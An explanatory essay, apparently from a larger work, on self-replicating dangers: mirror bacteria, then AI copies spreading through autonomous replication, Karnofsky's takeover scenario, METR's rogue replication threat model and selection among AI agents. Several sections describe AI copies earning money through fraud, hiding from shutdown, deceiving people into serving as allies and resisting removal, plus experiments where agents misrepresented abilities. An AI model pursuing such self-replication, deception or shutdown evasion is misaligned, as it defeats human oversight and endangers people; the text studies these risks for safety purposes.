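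The scenario is serious because a mirror bacterium, though unable to search for survivors, might be everywhere, travel with its victims and ruin their environment. Ocean currents, animals and travellers would carry it as they carry other bacteria, and it could persist in soil and water between hosts. Most arrivals in a new place might die out, but any colony that took hold would be nearly impossible to remove. It would also be harder to notice than grey goo, which would produce detectable heat.

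Medicine would offer some protection. Cooper and Sweere expect two existing families of antibiotics, the fluoroquinolones and the sulphonamides, to remain as potent against mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Most existing antibiotics may work less well. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports simulations in which antibiotics bound more weakly to mirror versions of their targets. Even effective antibiotics usually rely on the immune system to clear the infection. If mirror bacteria evaded it, every patient would be like someone with a severe immune deficiency, for whom infections can be fatal despite strong treatment.

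Mirror bacteria would be harder to control outdoors. Scientists could release mirror phages to kill them, but a specialist predator dies off as its prey becomes scarce, so it rarely eliminates the prey over a large area. The technical report, which Hanks quotes in *The Debrief*, concludes that mirror phages might lower the bacteria's peak population but have "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage.

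Containment would therefore have to work every time. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental, and the true number is probably higher. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as Bostrom proposed for microscopic machines. That could keep an accidental escape from spreading, but it would not stop someone from deliberately making a version without the safeguard, which worries Cooper and Sweere more.

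### How far off it is

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), the range is 10 to 50 years, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the *Science* article, says the timing depends on how many steps turn out to be hard.

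Two big steps remain before anyone could build a mirror bacterium. Chemists can make mirror versions of some large molecules, but not of the ribosome, the complex machine that builds a cell's proteins. And nobody has assembled a living cell, mirror or normal, from non-living parts.

Grey goo would need a machine that may be impossible to build, whereas a mirror bacterium could follow the design of an ordinary bacterium, because mirror-image molecules react with each other just as the ordinary ones do. There is therefore less doubt about whether a mirror bacterium could exist than about how long it would take to make one and how well it would survive outside the lab.

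### Doubts about survival in the wild

In September 2025 the US National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject, where some scientists were much less sure of the danger. According to *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), participants said significant evidence was lacking and left open whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments.

Competition for food may be the most serious doubt. Ordinary bacteria also eat the nutrients that have no handedness, and they can eat everything else as well. In crowded soil, a mirror bacterium might get so little food that its births never exceeded its deaths, even if the deaths were few. Cooper and Sweere accept that it would spread only where there was enough food, and they don't know how many such places there are. But it would not have to succeed everywhere, and the inside of an animal that cannot clear an infection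 would be a sheltered place to grow.

Natural substances might also poison mirror bacteria. Some substances that cells make are harmful in their mirror-image form, and a natural environment contains dozens that would be foreign to a mirror cell. The limited research so far has found harm only at concentrations higher than those in nature, but nobody has tested the whole mixture.

Participants also warned of survivorship bias. Biologists study the organisms that survived, while the fossil record is full of those that did not, so examples of successful invaders may make a newcomer's chances look better than they are. This is a good reason to doubt that any one escape would take hold. It is less reassuring if there are many escapes, or if someone deliberately releases the bacteria again and again.

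Derda and colleagues also disputed the claim about immunity in a 2025 reply to the *Science* article, arguing that immune systems might recognise the mirror versions of glycans, the sugar chains that coat cells. The workshop's proceedings mention evidence that some antibodies bind more readily to right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against a mirror cell. However, the body needs early alarm signals before it makes most antibodies in quantity, and a mirror bacterium is expected to avoid triggering them. If mirror glycans triggered these signals, much of the argument for a lethal infection would weaken.

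Researchers can investigate most of this without building anything dangerous. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, which already exist. They can also grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, because an ordinary cell with mirror food is in the same position as a mirror cell with ordinary food. Until researchers do more of these experiments, the doubts will mostly remain open questions, as will parts of the original case. Cooper and Sweere's primer restates that case carefully but isn't an independent check on it. Cooper signed the *Science* article, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisers co-wrote that article and which asked the National Academies to hold the workshop.

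### Where to stop

Almost nobody defends making mirror bacteria, but there is a dispute over how much other research to restrict to prevent it. Enzymes in the body cannot easily break down mirror molecules, so drugs made from these molecules could last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. Adamala and colleagues want work on such drugs to continue without new restrictions. They would forbid anyone to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, or to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria.

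The mirror ribosome is the hard case because it could make mirror proteins for medicine but would also remove one of the main obstacles to mirror life. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Others at the National Academies workshop thought that making a living mirror cell would still be very difficult even with a mirror ribosome, so an early ban would hold back useful research for little gain in safety.

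The law professor Alta Charo warned the workshop that carelessly drafted bans can cover research they were not meant to stop. Bans on human cloning in the 1990s often defined cloning so loosely that they covered pure laboratory work, and bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryo research by mistake. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* complains more generally that discussion has concentrated on the dangers. This criticism is stronger for mirror molecules than for mirror bacteria, because chemists can make the useful molecules without the bacteria.

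So far official bodies have offered only advice. In July 2025 a draft report by UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life, though Charo pointed out that nothing would enforce it. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety acknowledged the possible risks and supported further discussion and continued work on mirror drugs. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a workshop poll in which 80 percent said governments should already be considering regulation and 6 percent disagreed.

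The advice in 2026 was similar. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a method they had developed for judging risky experiments on germs. They concluded that mirror molecules were worth pursuing, but that the potential risks of mirror organisms far outweighed the benefits. In October, the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism said in *Advances and risks in mirror life research* that prevention was more advisable than countermeasures. Laboratories are not bound by any of these statements.

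### A fungus that destroyed species

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is a smaller-scale natural precedent. It infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which absorb water and salts through their skin. A heavy infection upsets the balance of salts in the blood until the heart stops. People spread the fungus around the world, largely through the trade in live amphibians, and it reached many species that had no effective defence. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in about 500 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of about 90. Other biologists replied that the data behind these figures were deficient, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but few doubt that the fungus has wiped out whole populations.

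The chytrid fungus has no intelligence and nobody designed it. Much of its ability to wipe out species comes from its wide range of hosts. A disease with only one host tends to fade as that host becomes rare, because R, the average number of new infections each case causes, falls below 1. The chytrid fungus also lives on species that tolerate it, which keep spreading it while the last members of a vulnerable species die. A mirror bacterium with many hosts and a reservoir in soil or water would have the same advantage on a larger scale.

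But the fungus probably eliminated only about 1 percent of the more than 8,000 known amphibian species. The worst-hit species tended to live in small areas with wet climates, whereas humans live almost everywhere and can work out what is killing them. That ability has even helped some frogs. The Panamanian golden frog seems to have vanished from the wild, but it survives in zoos, where keepers can treat the infection and keep the fungus out.

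For the reasons above, drugs would protect people less well from a mirror bacterium than from an ordinary one. Shelter is more promising, because heat, chlorine and fine filters work equally well on both. David Vetter, a Texan boy born in 1971 without a working immune system, lived for 12 years in sterile plastic enclosures. People outside supplied his clean air, food and everything else, which a community of survivors would have to provide for itself. If mirror bacteria killed the main crops, the community would also have to farm under cover. Nobody has shown whether a group large enough to rebuild could do this for generations. If some people proved resistant, or some regions remained habitable, humanity could survive despite an appalling number of deaths.

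Human extinction is therefore much less certain than a catastrophe, even if everything Adamala and colleagues fear about infection is true. Yet the organism they describe has little power. It would probably grow more slowly than the bacterium it was copied from, it would have no working toxins, and it could not plan. In a world that already had mirror phages and mirror grazers, it would be an ordinary microbe. How powerful a replicator must be depends on what resists it, and a very weak one could cause a catastrophe where nothing can eat, infect or recognise it.

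## The view that AI of human ability would be enough once it copied itself

A mindless replicator can grow only where conditions are suitable. An AI system might be able to plan, earn money, hire people and change its methods when one stopped working. Some researchers think these ordinary human abilities would be enough to threaten humanity if there were a very large number of copies of the system.

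Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, any of which would be an existential catastrophe if permanent. He supposes, without arguing for it, that people for some reason keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether those systems could succeed.

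### Three hundred million copies

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A second copy needs only storage for the file and chips to run it on, without another round of training. Once training ends, the chips used for it can run copies.

To estimate how many, Karnofsky used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that compares the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain. He assumed that training the first human-level model would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power spent on training could then run a single copy for

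10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies working for a year each. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the active and reserve US armed forces, and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies continuously. Doing the same training in 100 days would require faster chips, which could run about 1.2 billion. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same amount of training would cut the 317 million to about 32 million. But he points out that her central estimates for training are also higher, so using her estimates throughout would give more copies,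 though the AI would arrive later.

The estimate depends on training a model taking vastly more computation than running it, but the gap is smaller for the language models people have built. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on, and about two for every token it generates. In the time it takes to train the model, the same chips could therefore generate about three tokens for each one in the training data. If a model is trained on 30 trillion tokens in three months and each copy generates 50 tokens a second, the chips could run about 230,000 copies at once. The number would be lower in practice because chips usually work less efficiently when a model is generating text.

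That is the workforce of a very large company, but less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The difference in labour may be smaller, since a copy that writes 50 tokens a second and never sleeps could do the work of several people. But the first population would not rival humanity in numbers unless training took far more computing power relative to running, or the copies obtained many more chips.

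### From numbers to power

Karnofsky expects the first copies to earn the money to run more. They could do well-paid remote work or trade on financial markets, rent extra hardware, and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

People could respond by switching off the computers, so the copies would need a place safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls a headquarters, before they acted openly. They might use deception, threats or honest offers to recruit human allies who would be the property's legal owners. They might stay in a company's data centre while appearing to do their assigned work. If armies already relied on AI to operate drones, the copies might be able to defend some territory, or trade their help for a government's protection.

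From a headquarters, the copies could build factories, design weapons and gain access to other people's computers. Once the copies could do enough damage, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI, by contrast, might be impossible to deter. When the copies attacked, AI systems elsewhere could join them, and people would lose the use of many of their own machines.

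None of this takes superhuman ability, since people already run front companies, bribe officials and break into computers. But a headquarters is harder to defend than a small country. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and anyone who knows where it is can try to cut off the supply. The copies would have to stay hidden, or at least keep people unsure of what they were doing, until they could defend themselves. Weapons research might shorten that period. A group far too small to fight an army might still be able to help make an engineered germ, which would then spread by reproducing itself.

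Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because rebels often avoid hopeless fights and then rise together when they see a chance. The comparison is imperfect because many people in a civil war expect to gain from a rebel victory, whereas almost everyone would lose if AI defeated humanity. People would therefore have more reason to unite against AI, but they might not do so in time.

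In the main version of this scenario, people make most of the copies because the copies are useful. Karnofsky also considers a second version, the only one that needs an AI that copies itself, in which people run only a few human-level systems. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for a spark, because suitable computers would be everywhere and one escaped system could multiply with little competition for them.

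### A population outside anyone's control

Such an AI would need what researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adjust to obstacles without human help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) traces the scenario to a proposal by Google DeepMind and other researchers in May 2023. In that proposal, an AI agent earns money, acquires computing power, copies and improves itself, and uses its copies to earn more money.

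The most detailed analysis came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its founder, Barnes, had described the general method in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*: find the most plausible way a system could cause an existential catastrophe, work out what abilities it would need, and test for them. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes applied this method to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024).

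The scenario begins with AI agents running outside anyone's control, because someone stole the weights, a developer published them, or a model copied them out. The agents earn money and spend it on chips to run more copies. They spread across many hidden sites, so the authorities cannot easily shut most of them down. Eventually there are enough copies to do serious harm with their combined labour.

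The authors defined "large" as more than 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that companies use to train and run AI, or the equivalent. They thought the agents could raise the money, since taking over 5 percent of the existing business in email fraud against companies would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The authors also estimated that gaming chips sold to the public provide roughly a tenth of the computing power available for running AI, so checks on large buyers would not cut off every supply of chips.

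These figures are roughly consistent. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), two H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, so renting 10,000 for a year would cost about $220 million to $350 million. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so by Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each copy needs, 10,000 of them could run up to 100,000 copies. A criminal organisation of that size would be a serious problem for any government, but about 3,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's first population.

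Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to replication on this scale, but they disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum abilities would reach it. Banks and police would respond to a surge in fraud, and human criminals could use the same models. METR gave this threshold lower priority than other dangers. That seems a reasonable use of limited testing time, because a population that can barely pay its rent does little harm. To do great harm, it would need other abilities, such as expert hacking, that researchers can test for separately.

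### Hard to shut down or able to take over

Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that researchers and governments were neglecting the danger. Large companies tested their own models for ARA, but this did not address open-weight models, which anyone can download. Segerie and Gédéon found that most of the people they met, including those in charge, had never heard of the problem. They wanted a non-proliferation treaty before systems capable of ARA existed.

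On this view, the turning point comes when a copy can earn enough to cover its running costs. In an invented example, each copy costs $3 an hour to run, earns $3.30, and spends its surplus on more copies each month. The population then grows by 10 percent a month, doubling in a little over seven months. Growing from one copy to 10,000 takes about eight years, which is far too slow to surprise anyone. If each copy earns $6 an hour instead, the population doubles every month and reaches 10,000 in just over 13 months.

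Segerie and Gédéon expected the population of AI copies to level off and persist. People would keep the weights in circulation, and one surviving copy could start the process again. Shutting down the internet would disrupt food supplies and might still miss dormant copies on private computers. Segerie and Gédéon gave a 60 percent chance that AI with the full ability to adapt, hide and resist shutdown would begin an irreversible, gradual loss of human control. They did not expect the first such systems to kill everyone, but were more afraid of the next generation, after selection had favoured the copies best at surviving.

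*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes a "point of no return" after which people could not restore control. But people might still control everything else even if they could not remove rogue copies, just as they live with soil bacteria that they could never eradicate.

Researchers who replied to Segerie and Gédéon distinguished AI of roughly human ability from superintelligence. One critic argued that rogue agents would have to keep evading the people trying to shut them down while improving as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would attract investigators. The critic thought a superintelligence could manage all this but doubted that a human-level system could. The critic was more worried about the millions of AI systems that people would deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks.

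Another participant answered that systems of roughly human ability might still be very hard to eliminate. Even with enormous resources, governments have struggled to destroy insurgencies and hacker networks made up of separate cells. But this participant did not claim that rogue AI could get even 5 percent of the world's AI chips, or that it could take over without much greater abilities or resources. The comparison with insurgencies supports both points, since many have lasted for decades without winning.

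Competition would also limit what rogue copies could earn. If anyone can legally rent the same model, customers have little reason to pay a rogue copy much more than the model costs to run. Honest work would then leave almost no money for making more copies, so to grow, the population would need crime, stolen computing power or some skill that the legal copies lacked.

A smaller population of rogue AIs could still do lasting damage without defeating anyone, by limiting what people can do later. If governments decided to slow down AI development, they could inspect companies, but rogue systems might carry on developing AI. One participant guessed that powerful AI at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20 percent less likely to work.

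### Red lines and company thresholds

In March 2024, scientists and policy experts from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists self-replication first among five red lines. It says that no system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. The ban also covers building new systems as capable as the original. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later IDAIS meeting, asked developers to demonstrate to their governments that their systems would not cross such lines.

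The Beijing wording forbids the ability to self-replicate, while the World Economic Forum (2025) forbids the act of doing so without authorisation. An agent that can operate a computer can usually copy a file, and researchers have since shown language models breaking into test machines and copying themselves onto them, so AI already violates the Beijing wording. A ban on the act is more workable, but it requires someone to monitor the model while it acts.

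AI companies have moved away from treating replication as a danger in its own right. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed it as an ability that required safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* split up Model Autonomy, the category that had included replication. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement among its Tracked Categories, for which it tests new models and sets levels that trigger safeguards. It moved autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to its Research Categories, which it studies without setting such levels.

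OpenAI explained that the account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough for it to track the danger. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also excludes from its definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) any harm that depends on abilities in its Tracked Categories, so it would treat a model that spread by expert hacking as a cybersecurity danger.

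*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that a company must also defend against dangers it cannot describe in detail, especially those from an AI acting on its own. METR's decision to give replication lower priority lends OpenAI some support, since METR has no models to sell. But a population of AI copies that people could not remove would fit OpenAI's own description of harm that is impossible to remedy. Separate tests for hacking and self-improvement could also miss a model that was only moderately good at each but could combine them well enough to survive.

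Current rules deal with replication mainly as part of a broader danger, loss of control. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), another developer's policy, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, but OpenAI's framework does not. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for self-replication as a step towards escaping human control.

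OpenAI divides the ability to escape control into three tiers. In the second, a model roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests. OpenAI gives the example of acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures" only in the third tier, where the model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks human ability would be enough. OpenAI calls its tiers exploratory, so they are weak evidence against him, but they make clear that the disagreement is about how much skill a system needs to grow while people are trying to stop it.

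### How close the models of late 2026 are

One rough measure of a model's ability is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Autonomous replication was thought to require tasks that would take a person weeks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives a doubling time of roughly four months for task length. At that rate, four doublings over sixteen months would bring the figure to about 36 hours, almost a full working week.

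This is an extrapolation, but it fits what the strongest models can do in December 2026. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they work as agents in large teams. If the trend continues, they will handle tasks of two working weeks around the spring of 2027, so the remaining gap in task length is small.

A replicator could spread with a success rate of 50 percent, which would be poor for an employee. If each copy gets three attempts to start another before someone removes it, and half the attempts succeed, each copy produces an average of 1.5 new ones (R = 1.5) and the population grows. But failed attempts can alert defenders, and most software tests include no defenders. These tests are therefore better evidence of whether a model could do the work than of whether it could keep doing it while people tried to shut it down.

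Karnofsky's argument assumes a system that can do long software tasks and everything else a remote worker can, including negotiating, managing people and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. Current models surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work, yet people still direct and check much of the models' work. The models are close to the ability that METR's scenario assumes, but have only part of the ability that Karnofsky's argument requires.

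### Whether the copies would act as one

Karnofsky includes cooperation in his premise, so he does not have to show that it would happen. Copies of one model start with the same weights and therefore the same tendencies, but this does not guarantee a common goal. Two people who both want to be king are rivals. Copies would compete for chips if each wanted to keep itself running, but they could cooperate if they all wanted the same outcome in the world, and each could predict the others by considering what it would do in their place.

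The copies' similarity is also a weakness, because a trick that fools or exposes one will probably work on many of the others. The copies would also be working for different people, with different instructions and information, and they would need an unmonitored way to communicate in order to conspire. They could still cooperate, but identical weights are not enough to show that they would.

The next question is how much work the copies could do together. Engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law for computers that share a job. If a fraction s of the job has to happen one step after another, n workers finish it faster than a single worker by a factor of

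1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If a tenth of a job consists of steps that must be done in order, even 300 million copies cannot finish it more than ten times faster than one copy could. If the sequential part is 1 percent, the limit is a hundred times faster. Weapons research probably has a large sequential part, because each experiment depends on the results of the last one and adding copies does not make a cell culture grow faster. Fraud has almost none, since a thousand copies can approach a thousand victims at once. Having many copies would therefore help more with earning money and breaking into computers than with inventing something that could defeat an army.

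Having many copies also helps with hard problems if the copies make different mistakes. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of finding a solution, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 copies will find it, but if they all share the same blind spot, 300 do no better than one. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won, but it was one of the hardest games of his career.

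For pure thinking, a thousand copies are no better than one mind that runs a thousand times faster. The fast mind could do each copy's work in turn, and it would finish sequential steps sooner. But copies in different places are harder to shut down than one fast machine, because the rest can carry on even if most are lost. Copying therefore does more to help an AI system survive than to make it more intelligent. The surviving copies may not keep the same goals, though, because copies that retrain themselves or learn from different experiences will gradually diverge.

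## The view that selection among copies would produce the danger

Karnofsky assumed that the copies would turn against people. Selection could cause this without anyone intending it, if the copies that spread fastest were not the ones that served people best.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set out the best-known version of this argument. It rests on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970:

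- Variation: the members of a population differ.
- Inheritance: later members resemble earlier ones.
- Differences in success: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes or living things, and Hendrycks argues that AI will meet them all. Companies, armies and private users will adapt AI agents to their own purposes, which creates variation. Developers build new systems from the designs, data and code of earlier ones, or imitate competitors' systems, so new systems inherit features of existing ones. People will adopt some systems widely and abandon others.

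On this account, selection could produce the danger even if the systems did not copy themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft now promotes a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. People did all the copying, yet one design spread and another died out. Selection would be harder to stop, however, if the systems could also copy themselves.

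### Harm without a hostile designer

Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Similarly, a cuckoo chick benefits from another bird's care without understanding evolution.

Suppose a company runs two AI systems that do similar work. One is easy to switch off, but the other has become so involved in daily operations that switching it off would stop the business. When the company next replaces its software, it is much more likely to replace the first system. If this happens at thousands of companies, most of the surviving systems will be hard to switch off, even if none of them started with a wish to survive.

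Competition could have a similar effect on honesty. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Other firms may then copy it. An AI system can also win customers by seeming more useful than it is.

Hendrycks expects competition to push people into letting such systems make more and more decisions, until people can no longer take back control and have become a "second-class species". This gradual loss of control would resemble the domestication that Butler imagined.

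### How quickly one variant replaces another

Suppose two variants of a self-copying agent grow at rates of 0.20 and 0.23 a day, so that one doubles about every three and a half days and the other every three. The faster variant starts as 1 percent of the population. For every copy of the slower variant, the number of copies of the faster one after t days is

(1 ÷ 99) × e^(0.03t)

The 0.03 is the difference between the growth rates. The variants are equally common when e^(0.03t) reaches 99, which takes ln 99 ÷ 0.03, or about 153 days. After another 153 days the faster variant makes up 99 percent of the population.

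Even if the faster variant began as one copy in a million, it would make up half the population in about 460 days. The size of its advantage matters more than its initial rarity, since halving the difference in growth rates doubles the wait.

No real population could grow at these rates for 153 days, because even the slower variant would multiply about 20 trillion times. But the calculation still works if something holds both variants back equally. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and defenders remove both variants at a rate of 0.21 a day. R is then about 0.95 for the slower variant and 1.10 for the faster one. The total falls to about 400 by day 130, so the defence seems to be working. It then rises to 1,000 again by day 225, when about nine-tenths of the copies are the faster variant.

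In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about this problem in the journal *PNAS*. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argued that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape that control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also pointed out that a replicator does not need superior intelligence to manipulate its victims, since the rabies virus has no mind and still changes the behaviour of mammals. On this view, the first replicator could be fairly weak, because selection would give its descendants some of the abilities it lacked.

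### Selection among AI agents in experiments

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether selection could change the behaviour of AI agents that had no information about it. Each population had 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one result from the other.

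The agents started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market they lost 500 for a wrong answer. In another they paid one unit for every token they wrote, with no penalty for wrong answers. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. A language model wrote the new agent's instructions by varying those of one of the five most profitable survivors. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

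| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, so they could not have been tailoring their behaviour to the market. The token market did not penalise accuracy, but accuracy collapsed there because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" saved money but made the answers far less accurate. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

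The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the rewriting model tended to make instructions more thorough. If so, selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse that tendency.

The experiment is good evidence that selection can change a trait nobody is selecting for, but it is weaker evidence of danger, because the researchers did all the copying and removing, and the agents became useless rather than hostile. Real customers who checked the answers would stop paying for them, so the result is more worrying for work that customers can't easily check.

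Other experiments have produced behaviour that is closer to harmful, but through processes less like natural selection. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities. Each agent adapted individually, by rewriting its own instructions after reviewing the results. In a 2025 study by El and Zou, training models to win an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully.

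### Whether perfect copies can evolve

A computer normally copies a file exactly, so a million copies of one model are identical and selection has no differences to act on. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not explain where most of the variation would come from. They note that most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

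Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, agrees that a model that only copies its weights cannot evolve, and looks for other ways a language model could reproduce. One replicator was a 1,791-byte program that trained a tiny language model to output the program's own code. The experiment's software then ran whatever the model produced, which trained the next model, and so on. The program corresponded to the chain in von Neumann's machine, and errors in the model's output were the mutations.

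Hintze followed this replicator for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Between 14 and 15 of the 20 were exact copies, and every mutation in the rest was fatal, because almost any change breaks a short program. When Hintze added text that the computer copies but does not run, one mutant survived with "ever" changed to "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change. Later experiments showed that selection could improve such replicators.

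But selection also lowered their mutation rates, since most mutations are harmful. A language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its rate to zero, which stops its evolution. Larger models also have difficulty passing on what they know. When Hintze tried having Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, teach an offspring from its own output, the process took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the offspring acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

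Copying errors are therefore an unlikely source of evolution in large AI models, but variation can come from elsewhere. People retrain models, change their instructions and merge parts of different systems. An agent can also rewrite its own notes and pass the new version to its copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that AI systems could inherit improvements their parents had learned or designed, so they would not have to wait for improvements to arise by chance.

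Boudry and Friederich object that borrowing across lineages makes AI less like a typical case of Darwinian evolution, because a successful feature no longer belongs to one line of descent. This does not make the feature less dangerous. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which makes antibiotic resistance spread faster.

### Breeding or wild evolution

The most important objection is about who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and gentleness, and an aggressive dog often leaves no offspring because its owner has it put down. Selection usually produces selfish animals in the wild, where nobody controls which ones reproduce. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks establishes selection in the broad sense, then draws a conclusion that follows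 only for selection that nobody controls.

They add that competition does not always make technology more dangerous. Aircraft became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed, because passengers cared about crashes and regulators investigated them.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this. A developer who selects against selfish traits may produce a less competitive system, and other developers can still build a more selfish one. People may also have come to depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it. And an AI system that understands how people choose between systems might hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so selection does not explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair criticism of the argument about deliberate deception, but it does not apply to a system that is merely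 hard to switch off, which spreads without hiding anything.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry quotes an objection from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that nobody controls AI development as a whole, and that users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that this was still breeding. A criminal who selects an AI system for attacking computers is responsible for the harm it does, but that does not make the system any safer. The responsibility matters mainly because people could, in principle, decide to stop.

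The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Breeders select cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the ability that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its obedience is weak evidence about agents that write software and operate computers.

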